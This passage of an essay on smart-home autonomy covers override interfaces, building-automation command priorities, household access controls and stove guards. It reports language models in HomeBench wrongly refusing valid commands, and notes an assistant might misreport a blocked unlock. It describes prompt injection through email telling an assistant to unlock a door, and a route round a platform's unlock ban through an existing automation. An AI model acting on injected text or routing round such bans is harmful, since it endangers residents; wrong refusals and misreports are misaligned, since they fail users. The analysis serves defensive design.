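*Preserving Sense of Agency* helps explain why people might accept an agent that runs by itself but dislike one that makes its own rules. The 2025 study recruited 21 people aged 18 to 34, 18 of them women, at an American university. They watched a 90-second film of a household robot and read about four versions of it, but did not use one themselves. One version was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was operated remotely by a professional, and one did only what the user directed by remote control. For each version, participants answered six questions,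 on a scale from 1 to 5, about how much control and responsibility they would feel.

The researchers fitted a model to the average ratings, which in rounded form is:

agency = 3.37 − 0.87A − 2.00T + 0.98AT + 1.25R

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, and T is 1 if a third party, such as the manufacturer or an operator, programs or controls it. R is 1 if the participant said she trusted that third party. The AT term applies only when both A and T are 1. The model predicts a rating of 3.4 for a robot the user controls directly, 2.5 for one she taught, and 1.5 for one running a manufacturer's program. Autonomy alone lowers the rating by less than one point, while a third party's involvement lowers it by two if the robot is not autonomous.

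If this carries over to heating, a schedule the user wrote herself should feel more like her own doing than one the manufacturer's software created, although both run without her. However, the description of the robot that learned from demonstrations also said that the user could take over with a controller, while the description of the autonomous robot did not. Participants may therefore have valued the override as much as the programming.

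For low-risk tasks such as watering plants and fetching the mail, participants favoured the autonomous robot and the one they could teach. For high-risk tasks, where they most wanted control, they ranked the autonomous robot last. Some ranked the user-controlled robot lower because they doubted they could operate it well. Participants at Essex had raised a similar worry about managing the flat.

### Stepping in for one evening

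A user who sets the agent's level of autonomy does so for many evenings in advance, and the level will not suit all of them. *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) proposes that users handle the exceptions by intervening in systems that normally run by themselves. An intervention makes a system depart from its planned behaviour while it is running. For example, a user might keep a motion-activated light on longer than usual or turn it off early, and the light would then return to its routine.

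They do not expect the user to supervise the system between interventions. Airline pilots find it hard to monitor automation for hours while it works and then to react in a crisis, and a householder has less training and less reason to try. But a person who isn't watching needs some way to learn that she can step in, and when she might want to.

The user needs to see what the system is about to do, whether she or the system is in charge, and what she can change. A heating display could show that the temperature will drop to 20 °C at ten and offer a button to keep it at 23. Announcing every such change would soon become tiresome, so Schmidt and Herrmann propose keeping ordinary operation in the background and drawing attention to unexpected behaviour. That works only if the designers can tell what the user would find unexpected. The drop at ten, for example, would surprise a guest but not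 the person who wrote the schedule.

Users must be able to interrupt the system quickly, with immediate effect, and end the interruption easily. Schmidt and Herrmann use a self-driving car to show how unclear it can be whether a user wants to hand control back. A passenger who presses the accelerator and then lifts her foot may want the car to slow down or to resume its own speed. Similarly, a user who turns a thermostat from 23 back to 20 °C may want 20 for the night or may be handing control back to the schedule.

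The system also has to let the user undo both its actions and her own without remembering the previous settings. A button that restores the schedule does this better than a dial she must return to the right place. Schmidt and Herrmann accept that an action cannot always be reversed, though its effects sometimes can. They also suggest previews that show a user what a change would do before she makes it.

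The interface has to make clear whether the user is intervening temporarily or changing the settings. In the earlier example of the dropped earring, the agents had to guess whether a brighter lamp was an exception or a new preference. Two buttons, "tonight" and "from now on", would let the user specify which. If the user pressed "tonight" five nights in a row, the agent could reasonably propose a permanent change. Schmidt and Herrmann also treat repeated interventions as a reason to reconfigure the system.

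They recommend that a user's interventions expire. Their example is automatic distance braking in lorries, where accidents regularly happen because drivers switch the system off and forget to switch it on again. Expiry is less obviously right for heating. Suppose a user sets 23 °C at eight and the schedule restores 20 °C at ten. If she knew that her change would last two hours, the system has done what she agreed to. If she thought it would last all night, the system has reversed her choice, and the display should have shown her when it would end.

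Schmidt and Herrmann argue from examples and established design rules, and report no user tests. Auda, Schneegass and Faltaous (2018) apply the idea device by device in *Control, Intervention, or Autonomy?*, and also report no user tests. They would let cleaning robots run alone, have lights work automatically with occasional intervention, and keep door locks under the user's control. They also see a continuing use for direct control of stoves, because a stove that turned itself on would be dangerous.

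Two proposals by Auda and colleagues show how the choice can go wrong. First, they would let windows darken themselves, partly to stop outsiders looking in, without any intervention after setup. The Essex participants were wary of delegating curtains because of a similar concern about privacy. Second, they suggest that a thermal camera could adjust a room to its occupant's body temperature so well that she would never need to intervene. But a user can want 23 °C for reasons that a camera doesn't measure, such as a guest who is about to arrive.

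### What people did at home

Some of the best evidence from occupied homes concerns electricity tariffs. In *Tariff Agent*, Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2016) gave British households software that could choose a new tariff every day. Ten people used it for 14 days, and another 12 used a revised version for 42. The tariffs were simulated, but the software applied them to each household's real consumption. Each participant had a budget, £30 in the first trial and £80 in the second, and received whatever remained as a shopping voucher.

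The software offered three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, it texted the user a suggestion, which she could accept by replying "Yes". At the middle level, it switched tariff and told her. At the highest, it switched without telling her, although she could look up what it had done. These roughly match levels 5, 7 and 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Alan and colleagues started everyone at the lowest level, which required the most effort, to see who would move to a less demanding one.

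Five of the ten people in the first trial and four of the 12 in the second moved to the middle level. The other 13 kept the default. Nobody in either trial chose full autonomy, even though a mistake would have cost them only part of a voucher. In the Essex survey, between 11 and 28 per cent of people picked full autonomy, depending on the system. The trials and the survey involved different people and tasks, so comparing them does not measure how far people's behaviour differs from their stated preferences. The comparison does suggest caution about how many people would use the highest setting.

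In interviews, participants who had let the software switch tariffs for them still wanted to know when it did. One said she was busy and wanted one less task, but the text message made her feel in control. The Essex participants similarly liked having rules in writing, although the tariff message came after the decision. Some people apparently accept an agent that acts first if it tells them promptly and they can change the result.

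In the second trial, users also got better results when they told the agent their plans. The software assumed that each day's consumption would match the day before. It predicted the best tariff correctly 65 per cent of the time on average, and users ended up with the best tariff 61 per cent of the time. But users could also enter their own estimate for the next day, for example if they expected to do the laundry. They did so 110 times, and on 85 of those days (77 per cent) they ended up with the best tariff. They may have entered estimates mainly on days that were easy to predict, so their input may not explain all of the improvement. Still, correcting an agent's predictions can work better than overriding its decisions.

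Morphome, a Finnish project summarised in Ball and Callaghan's survey paper, introduced automatic technology into people's homes over three years. Residents were happy to delegate lighting and a morning alarm, but they wanted to keep control of going to bed, because their bedtime depends on their mood, what is on television and much else. This suggests that a house that dims the lights and turns down the heating on a fixed schedule at night is automating a routine people would rather control themselves.

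### Where a setting falls short

Adjustable autonomy requires users, rather than designers, to decide how much an agent may do. A household with five systems, each with four levels of autonomy, has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations. Few people will compare many of them, so the factory settings will matter a great deal.

In the tariff trials, 13 of 22 people never left the default level. Some stayed on purpose, including one who said she would never let the software choose because she might disagree with it. Others may not have bothered to change it. Alan and colleagues started everyone at the same level, so their results can't separate preference from inertia, but a trial that started half the homes at the middle level could. Participants in the first trial also said they might want fewer reports in the long run, so the revised software let people reduce the daily reports. Everyone kept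 the daily default and said the reports were useful, which fits either explanation.

Default settings matter more when they give the agent more control. A user who leaves a device on full autonomy may have handed over decisions without realising it, whereas leaving it on suggestion-only just loses them some convenience. Leaving full autonomy switched on is also weak evidence that the user agreed to it. A cautious designer would therefore start the agent with little autonomy where mistakes would be serious, and let the user increase it later.

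Even a user who chooses carefully can't foresee every case. One tariff participant's flatmates ran several loads of laundry on a day she had expected to be ordinary. Another could overrule the software's choice of tariff for the next day, but only until nine o'clock. She saw the notice after that, so she put off her washing to suit the software's choice. A deadline that falls when people are out or asleep gives them little control, whatever level of autonomy they have chosen for the agent.

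In the first trial, a user at the middle level who wanted to pick a tariff by hand also had to change her setting to suggestion-only. To overrule the agent once, she therefore had to stop delegating to it entirely and remember to restore the setting afterwards. An interface built on Schmidt and Herrmann's principles would have let her change a single day's tariff without changing the level.

Users may also misunderstand what the agent is doing at the level they have chosen. Some tariff participants believed that the software learned their habits and grew more accurate with time, although it only copied the previous day's consumption, as its home page indicated. Confusion about which level is set could do more harm. For example, a user might think that her heating agent is on high autonomy, so that a new rule needs her approval, and ignore a notice about lower evening temperatures. If the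 agent is on full autonomy, the rule takes effect anyway. A label on the thermostat showing the current level would help, especially for people in the house who have never opened the app.

The autonomy levels at Essex and in the tariff trials don't settle whether an agent may refuse an explicit command. A user who selects full autonomy has agreed to let the agent learn and act without asking, but not necessarily to let it keep the room at 20 °C after she asks for 23. Ball and Callaghan cite a broader account of adjustable autonomy by Bradshaw and colleagues, in which a system can also vary an agent's permissions, duties and available resources. Permissions are closer to what an override requires. A user could allow the heating agent to delay a request by ten minutes but never refuse it, and allow the oven agent to refuse until she has heard the warning and repeated the command.

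## Rules that decide which command reaches the device

If a user lets her heating agent delay a request but never refuse it, something has to enforce that limit. In a connected home, this is usually the control layer, the platform that every command passes through before reaching a device. The control layer can rank commands, so that a higher-ranked one replaces a lower-ranked one, or it can block certain commands. If the agent is a language model, it may also decline a request itself, in which case the control layer never receives a command.

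### Sixteen levels for one fan

Operators of large buildings faced conflicting commands long before most households did. A time schedule, a facility manager and a service technician may all send commands to the same fan. BACnet, a communication standard for building automation, ranks these commands on 16 levels, with level 1 the highest. Each value they can set, such as whether the fan is on, has a priority array, a list of 16 slots. The OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains that each command goes into the slot for its level, and the device follows the command with the highest priority. If every slot is empty, the device uses a preset default.

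Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, from a German maker of industrial controllers, lists these uses for the levels:

| Level | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 3–4 | Available |
| 5 | Critical equipment control, such as defrosting |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times |
| 7 | Available |
| 8 | Manual operator |
| 9–16 | Available; a command that names no level goes to 16 |

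A fan that ventilates the stairwell of a block of flats might receive commands from a schedule at level 16, from the residents' wall panel at level 8 and from the smoke detection system at level 2.

| Time | Event | Level 2 | Level 8 | Level 16 | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | The schedule starts the fan | empty | empty | on | on |
| 8:00 | A resident turns it off because of the noise | empty | off | on | off |
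| 8:30 | The smoke system starts it to clear the air | on | off | on | on |
| 8:35 | The resident presses "off" again | on | off | on | on |
| 9:00 | The smoke system releases its command | empty | off | on | off |
| 10:00 | The resident releases hers | empty | empty | on | on |

At 8:35 the system accepts and stores the resident's command, but the fan keeps running however often the resident presses the button. A firefighter with a switch at level 1 could still stop the fan. At 9:00 it stops without anyone touching the panel, because the resident's earlier command is still in its slot.

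To release a command, the sender writes an empty value, NULL, to the same slot. Commands in the array do not expire on their own. If the resident had gone on holiday at 8:00 without releasing her command, the schedule would have had no effect until somebody cleared level 8. Schmidt and Herrmann's advice that interventions should expire addresses this problem.

Whether the resident's command takes effect also depends on the priority level the installer chose for the wall panel. If the panel sent its commands without a level, they would go to level 16, which the schedule also uses. Each level holds only one value, so the latest command would replace the one before it. The resident could turn the fan off, but the schedule would turn it on again at its next start time. Even at level 8, her commands would rank below those at level 6, which keep equipment running or idle for a minimum period to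 protect it from frequent switching. Her command to stop a fan that had just started might therefore take effect a few minutes late.

Manufacturers assign the available priority levels differently. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* gives level 7 to a delay for heavy equipment, which outranks an operator at a screen. Beckhoff's *Priority controller* gives level 7 to a person working at the control cabinet, who outranks an operator at the management system at level 8. Neither arrangement is obviously wrong, but a new operator could not predict either one from the standard's own list.

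KNX, a standard for homes and larger buildings, offers a simpler method called forced control. A forced-control message has two bits. The first shows whether the force is active and the second gives the state, so 11 forces a device on, 10 forces it off, and any message that begins with 0 ends the force. While the force lasts, the device ignores ordinary switch commands. A wind alarm might use it to keep an awning closed. Afterwards the device may return to its earlier state or adopt the latest ordinary command, depending on how the installer configured it. The message does not rank one forced command above another, so a designer who wants the fire alarm to outrank the wind alarm has to arrange that separately.

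Under both standards, the device follows a ranking of purposes that people set years earlier, so the fan does not need to weigh the danger of smoke against the annoyance of noise. The result is quick and reliable if the ranking is correct and the sensors work. But a smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast gets the same level 2 as one that detects a fire.

### Household goals in competition

BACnet's named levels suit a building with trained operators. In *Competitive Agents for Intelligent Home Automation* (2017), Michalski, Pohling and Holthaus of Bielefeld University derived a ranking for the home by asking potential residents. Their system uses small agents, each with one goal, such as keeping the lights off in empty rooms. They avoided machine learning so that an occupant puzzled by the house's behaviour could identify the goal behind it and switch off the agent responsible.

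In the first survey, 52 people named areas of home life that automation should improve. They then rated the five areas the researchers had in mind: comfort, assistance, energy saving, safety and security. They considered all five important and suggested no others except subdivisions of these. The survey also added 18 goals to the researchers' original 12. The team kept the 19 goals it could achieve in the university's test apartment.

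The second survey received 126 submissions. Participants compared pairs of goals, drawn from 171 possible pairs among 19 goals, and judged whether the two could conflict. If so, they chose the more important goal and described how they would handle the conflict. They also sorted the goals into the five areas. The researchers dropped assistance because participants always combined it with another area, such as comfort. The remaining areas, from highest to lowest priority, were safety, security, energy saving and comfort. Every safety agent therefore outranks every security agent, and a finer ranking settles conflicts within each area.

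When the last person leaves the house, one agent tries to keep all the lights off to save electricity, and another tries to switch some on at random to deter burglars. Each has to request the lights from a resource manager, which gives them to the security agent because security ranks above energy saving. The energy-saving agent then either stops or, if its design allows, pursues its goal with the remaining devices. Neither agent needs information about the other, so a designer can add new agents without rewriting the existing ones.

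Because energy saving always ranks above comfort, an agent that saves a fraction of a cent can override one that keeps the bedroom warm. Mozer's house in Colorado, by contrast, weighed the energy saved against the comfort lost. The Bielefeld design limits the effect of its ranking in two ways. Users who favour comfort can adjust how an agent pursues its goal, for example by making the agent for empty rooms wait longer before it turns off the lights. A person's command also always outranks a command from the system. An occupant can therefore have her 23 °C, but she has to ask for it, because a comfort agent can't override an energy-saving one.

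In the Bielefeld system's ranking, the resident's "off" would stop the stairwell fan even during a smoke alarm. BACnet ranks automatic life safety above an ordinary manual command but reserves level 1 for a person acting to protect life. BACnet's order is easier to defend for a hazard that could reach the neighbours, but the Bielefeld rule is enough for a bedroom light and much easier to explain to a family. Michalski and colleagues presented ongoing work with a draft interface and reported no trial with residents. Their participants ranked goals on a screen, and might rank energy saving lower on a cold evening.

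Language-model assistants complicate the rule that people's commands take priority. Suppose a user tells her assistant to turn on the hall light while an energy-saving agent is trying to keep it off. If the control layer treats the assistant as part of the system, the energy-saving agent can override her request. If it ranks the assistant as a person, the assistant's own guesses get the same priority as her requests. The control layer could rank requests and guesses separately, but it would have to rely on the assistant to label them honestly and correctly.

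### What the platform will not pass on

Some platforms avoid the problem for their most sensitive devices by blocking outside assistants from certain actions. In September 2026, Google opened early access to Home MCP, which lets AI agents from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, read and control the devices in a Google Home. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI applications to use outside data and tools. According to Digital Trends, the service requires a US subscription costing $20 a month. The owner also has to create a cloud project and configure the login and access credentials, which few casual users would attempt (Constantin, 2026, *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*).

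A connected agent can change a thermostat setting, switch lights and read the history of what devices have done. Google says that Home MCP limits how often agents can send commands and prohibits "sensitive actions like unlocking doors". The announcement names no other prohibited action, though its wording implies that there are others. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* also lists opening garage doors and disarming security alarms as prohibited. The newsletter AI Central's *Agents At The Door* reports that the ban on unlocking applies whatever other permissions the user has granted.

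If a user asks Claude to unlock the front door for a plumber, the request therefore fails, even though she owns the door, pays for the platform and chose the assistant. This is a narrow override, because she can still use a key or another control method her lock supports.

The ban has more to do with who sends a command than with the lock. Google's *lock unlock command*, documented for scripted automations, has a setting that locks a door when true and unlocks it when false. A user can therefore write a rule that unlocks her door, but an outside agent may not send the same command. AI Central also reports that agents cannot yet create automations through Home MCP, which closes one way round the ban. But if the user already has a script that unlocks the door whenever the hall light comes on, an agent allowed to switch on the light might unlock the door that way, and a platform that checks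 only individual commands would not detect it.

According to an undated Google help page, the Google Home extension in the Gemini app can't perform some actions on security devices, including locks and garage doors.

One good reason to apply such a rule without asking the user each time is that an assistant that reads her email may come across hidden instructions to open the door, an attack known as prompt injection. According to AI Central, the US National Security Agency listed this among its main concerns in guidance on MCP published in June 2026. To the platform, an unlock command that came from a malicious email can look the same as one the user requested. Obeying a single malicious command could let in a burglar, while refusing a genuine one makes the user spend a minute finding her phone. Because the first loss is so much larger, the rule for choosing between obeying, overriding and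 asking favours refusal even when the probability of error is very low, at least where the assistant is the only one available to ask.

Letting agents lock doors freely is riskier than it looks. Google's announcement mentions unlocking but not locking, yet a door locked at the wrong moment can shut a child out. The limit on how often an agent can send commands stops a faulty agent from switching the boiler on and off all night, but it could also block the command that would correct the fault.

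Home Assistant, an open-source platform, leaves more of these decisions to the household. Shivam's *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* contrasts the limits that Google sets for its users with those that Home Assistant users set themselves, device by device. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* explains that an outside AI application can use only the sets of tools that the user has chosen for it. One set covers the devices she has exposed to voice assistants. Another allows the application to read everything and perform any action, but only administrators can use it. A user can decide in advance that her assistant may control the heating but never the locks. If she exposes the locks, she gets the convenience that Google withholds but also takes on the risk.

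Amazon built its own home agent, Alexa+, instead of inviting in competitors. Shivam writes that when a user says a room is too hot, Alexa+ can turn on the air conditioner. It can also learn routines and recognise members of the household. The earlier Alexa asked users to confirm with a spoken PIN before it unlocked a door. A PIN keeps the decision with the user and stops a stranger from unlocking the door by shouting through the letterbox. But it shows only that the speaker knows the number, not that opening the door is a good idea, and anyone who overhears it can use it later.

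### When the model says no

A language model can also turn down a request before the platform applies any rule. In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 models could tell workable household instructions from unworkable ones. They simulated 100 homes, each with at least 47 devices, and used GPT-3.5 to write more than 170,000 instructions. An unworkable instruction named a device that was not there, such as an air purifier in a storeroom without one, or a function that the device lacked. The correct response to these was a fixed error code. The models received a list of every device, its state and its possible functions, and in half of the tests also saw four worked examples.

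The table gives the percentage of single-device instructions that six of the models handled correctly.

| Model | Valid, no examples | Valid, four examples | Invalid, no examples | Invalid, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 47 | 68 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43 | 82 | 11 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 80 | 39 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66 | 76 | 84 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 74 | 79 | 87 |
| o3-mini | 28 | 84 | 45 | 88 |

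Given examples, o3-mini failed to reject about 12 per cent of the invalid instructions, while LLaMA3-8B failed to reject nearly all of them. These figures are upper limits on wrong compliance, because responses in the wrong format also counted as failures. The models did worse when one instruction covered several devices. When every part of such an instruction was invalid, GPT-4o never fully succeeded without examples and succeeded 62 per cent of the time with them, though that test had only 97 instructions. When valid and invalid parts were mixed, the best model got everything right 38 per cent of the time.

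Models also refused instructions they should have carried out. In one case, a user asked for the bedroom light to be set to 50 per cent, and GPT-4o returned an error, apparently because the light was off. Mistakes of this type appeared in about 28 per cent of the GPT-4o errors that Li and colleagues analysed, but they did not report what share of all valid instructions the models wrongly refused. These wrong refusals matter more to the user here than correct ones, such as declining to start a purifier that does not exist, because they take a choice away from her.

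A model that wrongly obeys fewer invalid instructions may wrongly refuse more valid ones. Li and colleagues tried to shorten the input to a small version of Qwen2.5 by including only the rooms that seemed relevant to an instruction. The search often picked the wrong rooms, and for about three quarters of single-device instructions it returned nothing useful. The model then became worse at valid instructions and better at invalid ones, probably because it rejected more requests when the devices were missing from its input. A model that refused everything would score 100 per cent on the invalid instructions but be useless, so a low rate of wrong compliance means little unless the rate of wrong refusal is also reported.

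After Li and colleagues trained a small model on their household instructions, it outperformed GPT-4o, which had been given examples, on every type of task. It also handled two kinds of device that it had not seen in training.

The tested models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. *SMH-Bench*, from June 2026, is a broader test that runs the agent's commands in a simulated home and checks the final state, including whether the agent left unrelated devices alone. It also covers automations and memory.

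HomeBench's invalid instructions are mostly impossible rather than dangerous. Li and colleagues mention drunk users and slips of the tongue as reasons for testing them, and warn about kitchen appliances and unlocked doors. But a model can detect that a home has no purifier by checking a list of devices. To refuse to start a heater with a curtain hanging over it, the model would have to find out about the curtain and know that it could catch fire. A good score on the first task is weak evidence of ability at the second. *SMH-Bench* lists two newer benchmarks that deal with anomalies and safety, SmartHome-Bench (2025) and SmartBench (2026).

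### Exceptions and explanations

A resident who knows the levels in the stairwell fan's array can work out how the fan will respond to any combination of commands. A ban on unlocking is even easier to predict. A model's refusals are much harder to predict because they can change with the wording of a request or the text that the manufacturer puts before it. In HomeBench, four examples raised o3-mini's success on valid instructions from 28 to 84 per cent in the same homes. An update to the model could have a similar effect, and the user might notice only when a familiar request failed.

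Predictable rules handle exceptions badly, however. Suppose a woman at work learns that her father has collapsed at home, and she asks Claude to unlock the door for the paramedics. Home MCP blocks the command, whatever her explanation. On Home Assistant she could have exposed the lock months earlier, but her assistant would then have had access to it every day. BACnet reserves higher levels for exceptions, but somebody with access to those levels must be available. A language model can consider a situation that nobody planned for, but it can also act on a false story, as Briggs and Scheutz's robot would have done if the person had not meant to catch it.

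For a door lock, it makes sense to let the model request actions and leave the final check to a fixed rule outside it. If the model makes an error or receives deceptive input, the rule can still keep the door locked. A reading lamp needs no such check, and a second layer would only add another way for the user's command to fail. Where several layers can each block a command, the strictest one determines the outcome, so a user who relaxes the settings in one layer may see no change.

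A user whose command is blocked needs to know which layer blocked it. In a BACnet building, the software can show this. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes a display of the commands issued at each level, where operators can also release commands if their user privileges allow it. A resident at a wall panel has no such display and sees only that the fan doesn't respond. A platform's ban has a simple reason, but an assistant relaying it may garble it, or report that the door is open when the platform has blocked the command.

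The model's own explanation is the least dependable kind, since it may not be the real reason. HomeBench did not require one, because the correct response was the same error code whether a device or a function was missing. A user who gets that code cannot tell whether to rephrase the request, buy the missing device or report a fault.

It would be better if the layer that blocked the command generated the reply and the assistant passed it on unchanged. The reply would include the rule, who set it and whether the user can do anything about it. The assistant would only need to tell the resident on the stairs, "The smoke alarm is running this fan, which will turn off when the alarm ends."

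## Homes with several occupants, and occupants at risk

The Essex group's principle that "the user is king" and the proposed right to the last word both assume that a home has one user. Jones, Hara and Augusto found in *eFRIEND* that earlier ethical frameworks for intelligent environments tended to assume this too, although most such systems will probably serve several people. If those people disagree, an agent that obeys one of them has to override the others. When it explains why a command failed, it may have to name another member of the household.

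### Three people and one thermostat

Suppose Amir wants the living room at 18 °C, Beth wants 21 and Carol wants 24. Carol owns the house, and Amir was the last to change the thermostat. The agent could follow any of four rules.

| Rule | Setting | Whose choice the agent overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three requests | 21 °C | Amir's and Carol's, each altered by 3 degrees |
| Last command | 18 °C | Beth's and Carol's, reversed |
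| Owner's command | 24 °C | Amir's and Beth's, refused |
| Taking turns, one evening each | 18, 21, then 24 °C | Two people's each evening, delayed until their turn |

The mean suits Beth perfectly only because her preference happens to lie in the middle. It also rewards exaggeration. If Carol asks for 33 °C, the mean rises to the 24 °C she really wants, and if Amir then asks for 9 °C, it falls back to 21 °C. The agent could instead use the median, the middle of the three requests, which neither Carol nor Amir can shift by exaggerating, but the home would then be set to Beth's preferred temperature every evening.

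When occupants disagree about the heating, an agent that follows the most recent command favours whoever goes to bed last or has the app open. It also lets the occupants keep reversing one another's commands. Following the owner's command settles the disagreement, but whether someone owns the boiler has little to do with whether they are cold.

Taking turns gives each person their chosen temperature one evening in three. Over those three evenings, Amir is 0, 3 and 6 degrees away from his choice, a total of nine degrees. At the mean he is 3 degrees away every evening, which gives the same total. If a gap of six degrees is more than twice as bad as a gap of three, he and Carol are both worse off taking turns. Beth is worse off either way, because the mean is exactly the temperature she wanted. Taking turns works better for a television, because programmes can't be averaged.

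None of these rules depends on why people want a particular temperature. Carol might feel cold because she has poor circulation, or Amir might feel hot because he has just come in from a run. The agent can enforce a priority ranking, but the household has to agree on it first. Heating the rooms separately would avoid some of the conflict.

### What seven households did with access controls

Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, built an app for sharing a smart home and tested it for about a month in seven households around Seattle. The 19 participants included couples, flatmates and families with children.

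Four principles guided the design. The first was flexible access control, to suit relationships as different as those with a spouse and with a cleaner. The second was user agency, meaning that people with less technical skill should also be able to find and use the devices. The third was respect among users, for example by making it harder to disturb someone by controlling devices remotely. The fourth was transparency about what the home was doing and why.

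The app gave each person the role of administrator, child or guest, and only administrators could change settings or add people. They could reserve a device for certain people, or allow someone to use it only when at home or near the device, which the app detected with Bluetooth beacons. A restricted person could still use a device if an authorised person was nearby, or could send a request that someone with more authority approved or denied immediately. The app also notified people when a device changed state.

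In the first interviews, participants suggested many uses for the restrictions, but most households tried them for a few days and then returned to the least restrictive settings. Only one household, of three flatmates, kept any limits on who could use a device. They reserved each bedroom's lights for its occupant, but none of them ever tried to switch another's lights, so the rule never blocked anyone.

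The most common reason for dropping the controls was trust. People also wanted to turn off a forgotten light from anywhere, and one participant said they needed to do this more often than they needed any restriction. Complexity discouraged others. When participants asked for location rules that could differ for each person, the number of options for each device rose from 3 to 3 per person, or 15 for a family of five. One woman wanted her nanny to control the lights only while at work, but decided adding her to the app was too much effort.

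People could bypass the controls by speaking to an Amazon Echo, which sent commands to the devices without going through the app.

The trial is good evidence that people who get on well need few formal rules for their lights. It is weaker evidence about heating, because only one of the seven homes had a connected thermostat, and Zeng and Roesner cite earlier research that found conflicts over thermostat settings. They also deliberately excluded abusive households, and their advertisements attracted people already interested in smart homes.

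### When one occupant sets the rules

An agent can favour one occupant over the others just by enforcing rules that person wrote. The others may not know a rule exists until the agent refuses them something. *A Design Philosophy for Agents in the Smart Home* (Seymour, 2020) lists harm to relationships among the recurring concerns in smart home research, because the technology does not account for the household's existing social order.

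The person who writes the rules is often the one who is best with technology. Zeng and Roesner cite Geeng and colleagues, who found that such people had more access to devices, knew more about what others were doing and could restrict them. In one Seattle home, a woman gave her husband the role of a child after he had accidentally paired some devices several times, which stopped him from changing the access controls or the arrangement of rooms. This may have prevented more accidents, but it left her to decide when he could have those powers back. Samsung SmartThings, the commercial platform the app ran on, was cruder, since an administrator could only make another person a full administrator or give them no account.

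Parents have a better claim than most people to set rules for others, and even Mill made an exception for children. Two mothers in the trial wanted to stop their children from switching security cameras on or off. They were even more interested in limiting screen time, for example by cutting power to the television. But one of them gave the child role to a daughter aged between 18 and 24 as well as to a teenage son. An adult who lives with her parents may have to accept house rules, but for a different reason than a six-year-old. A third mother would have let her teenage son control the lights from school because he was responsible. Asking parents to review a child's role every year would help keep it appropriate as the child matures.

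The evidence on landlords is more about watching tenants than about refusing their commands. An earlier study by Zeng and colleagues found people who did not know that cameras were sending notifications to their landlord. A landlord who keeps the administrator account could also cap the heating, but that possibility does not show how often landlords do it.

Zeng and Roesner cite reports of abusers who used their control of the whole smart home to harass their victims remotely, passing it off as automatic behaviour. A woman who finds the heating off at midnight may not know whether her partner, a schedule or a fault turned it off. The Seattle app's notifications named anyone who changed a device through the app. Because of limits in SmartThings, they labelled all other changes "Triggered by an automation or manually". An abuser could therefore have concealed their role by programming a change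 in advance.

Zeng and Roesner acknowledge that their design would not protect someone from an abusive administrator. The same kind of restriction that keeps a toddler from using the oven can also keep a partner from using the heating. Their suggestion to let anyone near a device operate its basic functions, as with a wall switch, was meant to make smart homes easier to join, but it might also help here. If local commands also outranked remote ones, a woman at home could restore the heating after her partner had turned it off from elsewhere, though this would not help while he was in the house, because his commands could be local too.

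### A stove that turns itself off

When occupants disagree, an override puts one person's wishes ahead of another's. The case for it is stronger when an occupant may not recognise a danger, such as a pan left on a hot stove. *Liesipalojen syttyminen, vaikutukset ja ehkäisy* (Hostikka, Castagnoli and colleagues, 2024), a Finnish study of stove fires, describes three devices that can help. A timer turns the stove off after a period the cook sets. A stove alarm sounds when the hob gets unusually hot but cannot cut the power. A stove guard sounds an alarm and then cuts the power if nobody responds.

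The guard's sensor sits under the cooker hood or on the wall behind the stove, where it mainly measures infrared radiation from hot surfaces. The Swedish cost-benefit analysis *Nyttoanalys av spisvakt och portabelt sprinklersystem vid bostadsbränder* (Runefors and Frantzich, 2017) explains that some models also detect movement in the room or measure the stove's power use. These extra sensors mainly help to avoid false alarms. The guard gives an alarm before it overrides the user, and if nobody reacts, the sensor signals a switch behind the stove or in the fuse box to cut the power.

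*What you should know about stove guard*, from Norway's civil protection authority (DSB), explains how a stove guard cuts the power but not how the cook gets it back. The reset method determines who has final control over the stove. A button beside the hob would let the cook finish dinner after a false alarm, but it would also let someone who had forgotten a pan turn the heat back on and walk away again. A reset in a locked fuse box would prevent that, but the cook would have to wait for help. A flat battery can also make the stove unusable, and Runefors and Frantzich note that wireless guards warn when the battery is low to prevent this.

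Since 2010, Norway has required stove guards in all new homes and wherever a household installs a new stove circuit. The rule covers all electric hobs but not gas ones. Since 2014, the guards have had to meet a European standard, EN 50615, according to FG's *Regler for komfyrvakt*, the rules of a Norwegian approval scheme. In Finland, electrical standards have required guards in new housing for older people and other special groups since 2023, according to the manufacturer Safera's page *SFS 6000 see where a stove guard is now mandatory*. Neither rule depends on an individual occupant's risk, though Finland's is limited to groups at higher risk.

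### Fires prevented and dinners interrupted

It is hard to tell how many fires these rules have prevented. Norwegian fire services responded to 3,344 home fires in 2017, and DSB's *Evalueringsrapport Komfyrvaktkampanjen 2018* classes 1,516 of them (45 per cent) as incipient stove fires. The rule was then seven years old but covered older kitchens only if they were rewired, so the figure shows the size of the problem more than the effect of the guards. Safera's *Stove guards are selected on the basis of reliability* claims that the requirement "rapidly and demonstrably" improved safety, but Safera sells guards, and a national trend alone cannot separate the guards' effect from that of safer stoves or public campaigns.

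Early guards often failed in tests. Runefors and Frantzich cite a Norwegian trial in which only three of seven gave satisfactory protection, and Swedish trials in which guards acted correctly in 33 of 68 simulated incidents. The guards that Hostikka and colleagues tested did much better, detecting the danger before anything caught fire in every test except when an insulating object on the hob hid the hot surface. Two manufacturers, including Safera, had donated the guards, so an independent test of guards bought in shops would be useful.

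The exception matters because people often leave things on the hob. In the Finnish tests, kitchen items other than food caught fire about 80 per cent of the time, after a little over six minutes on average, compared with about 35 per cent for cooking oil and butter. Hostikka and colleagues recommend combining a guard with an induction hob, which heats only objects that contain iron and so prevents many fires without overriding anyone.

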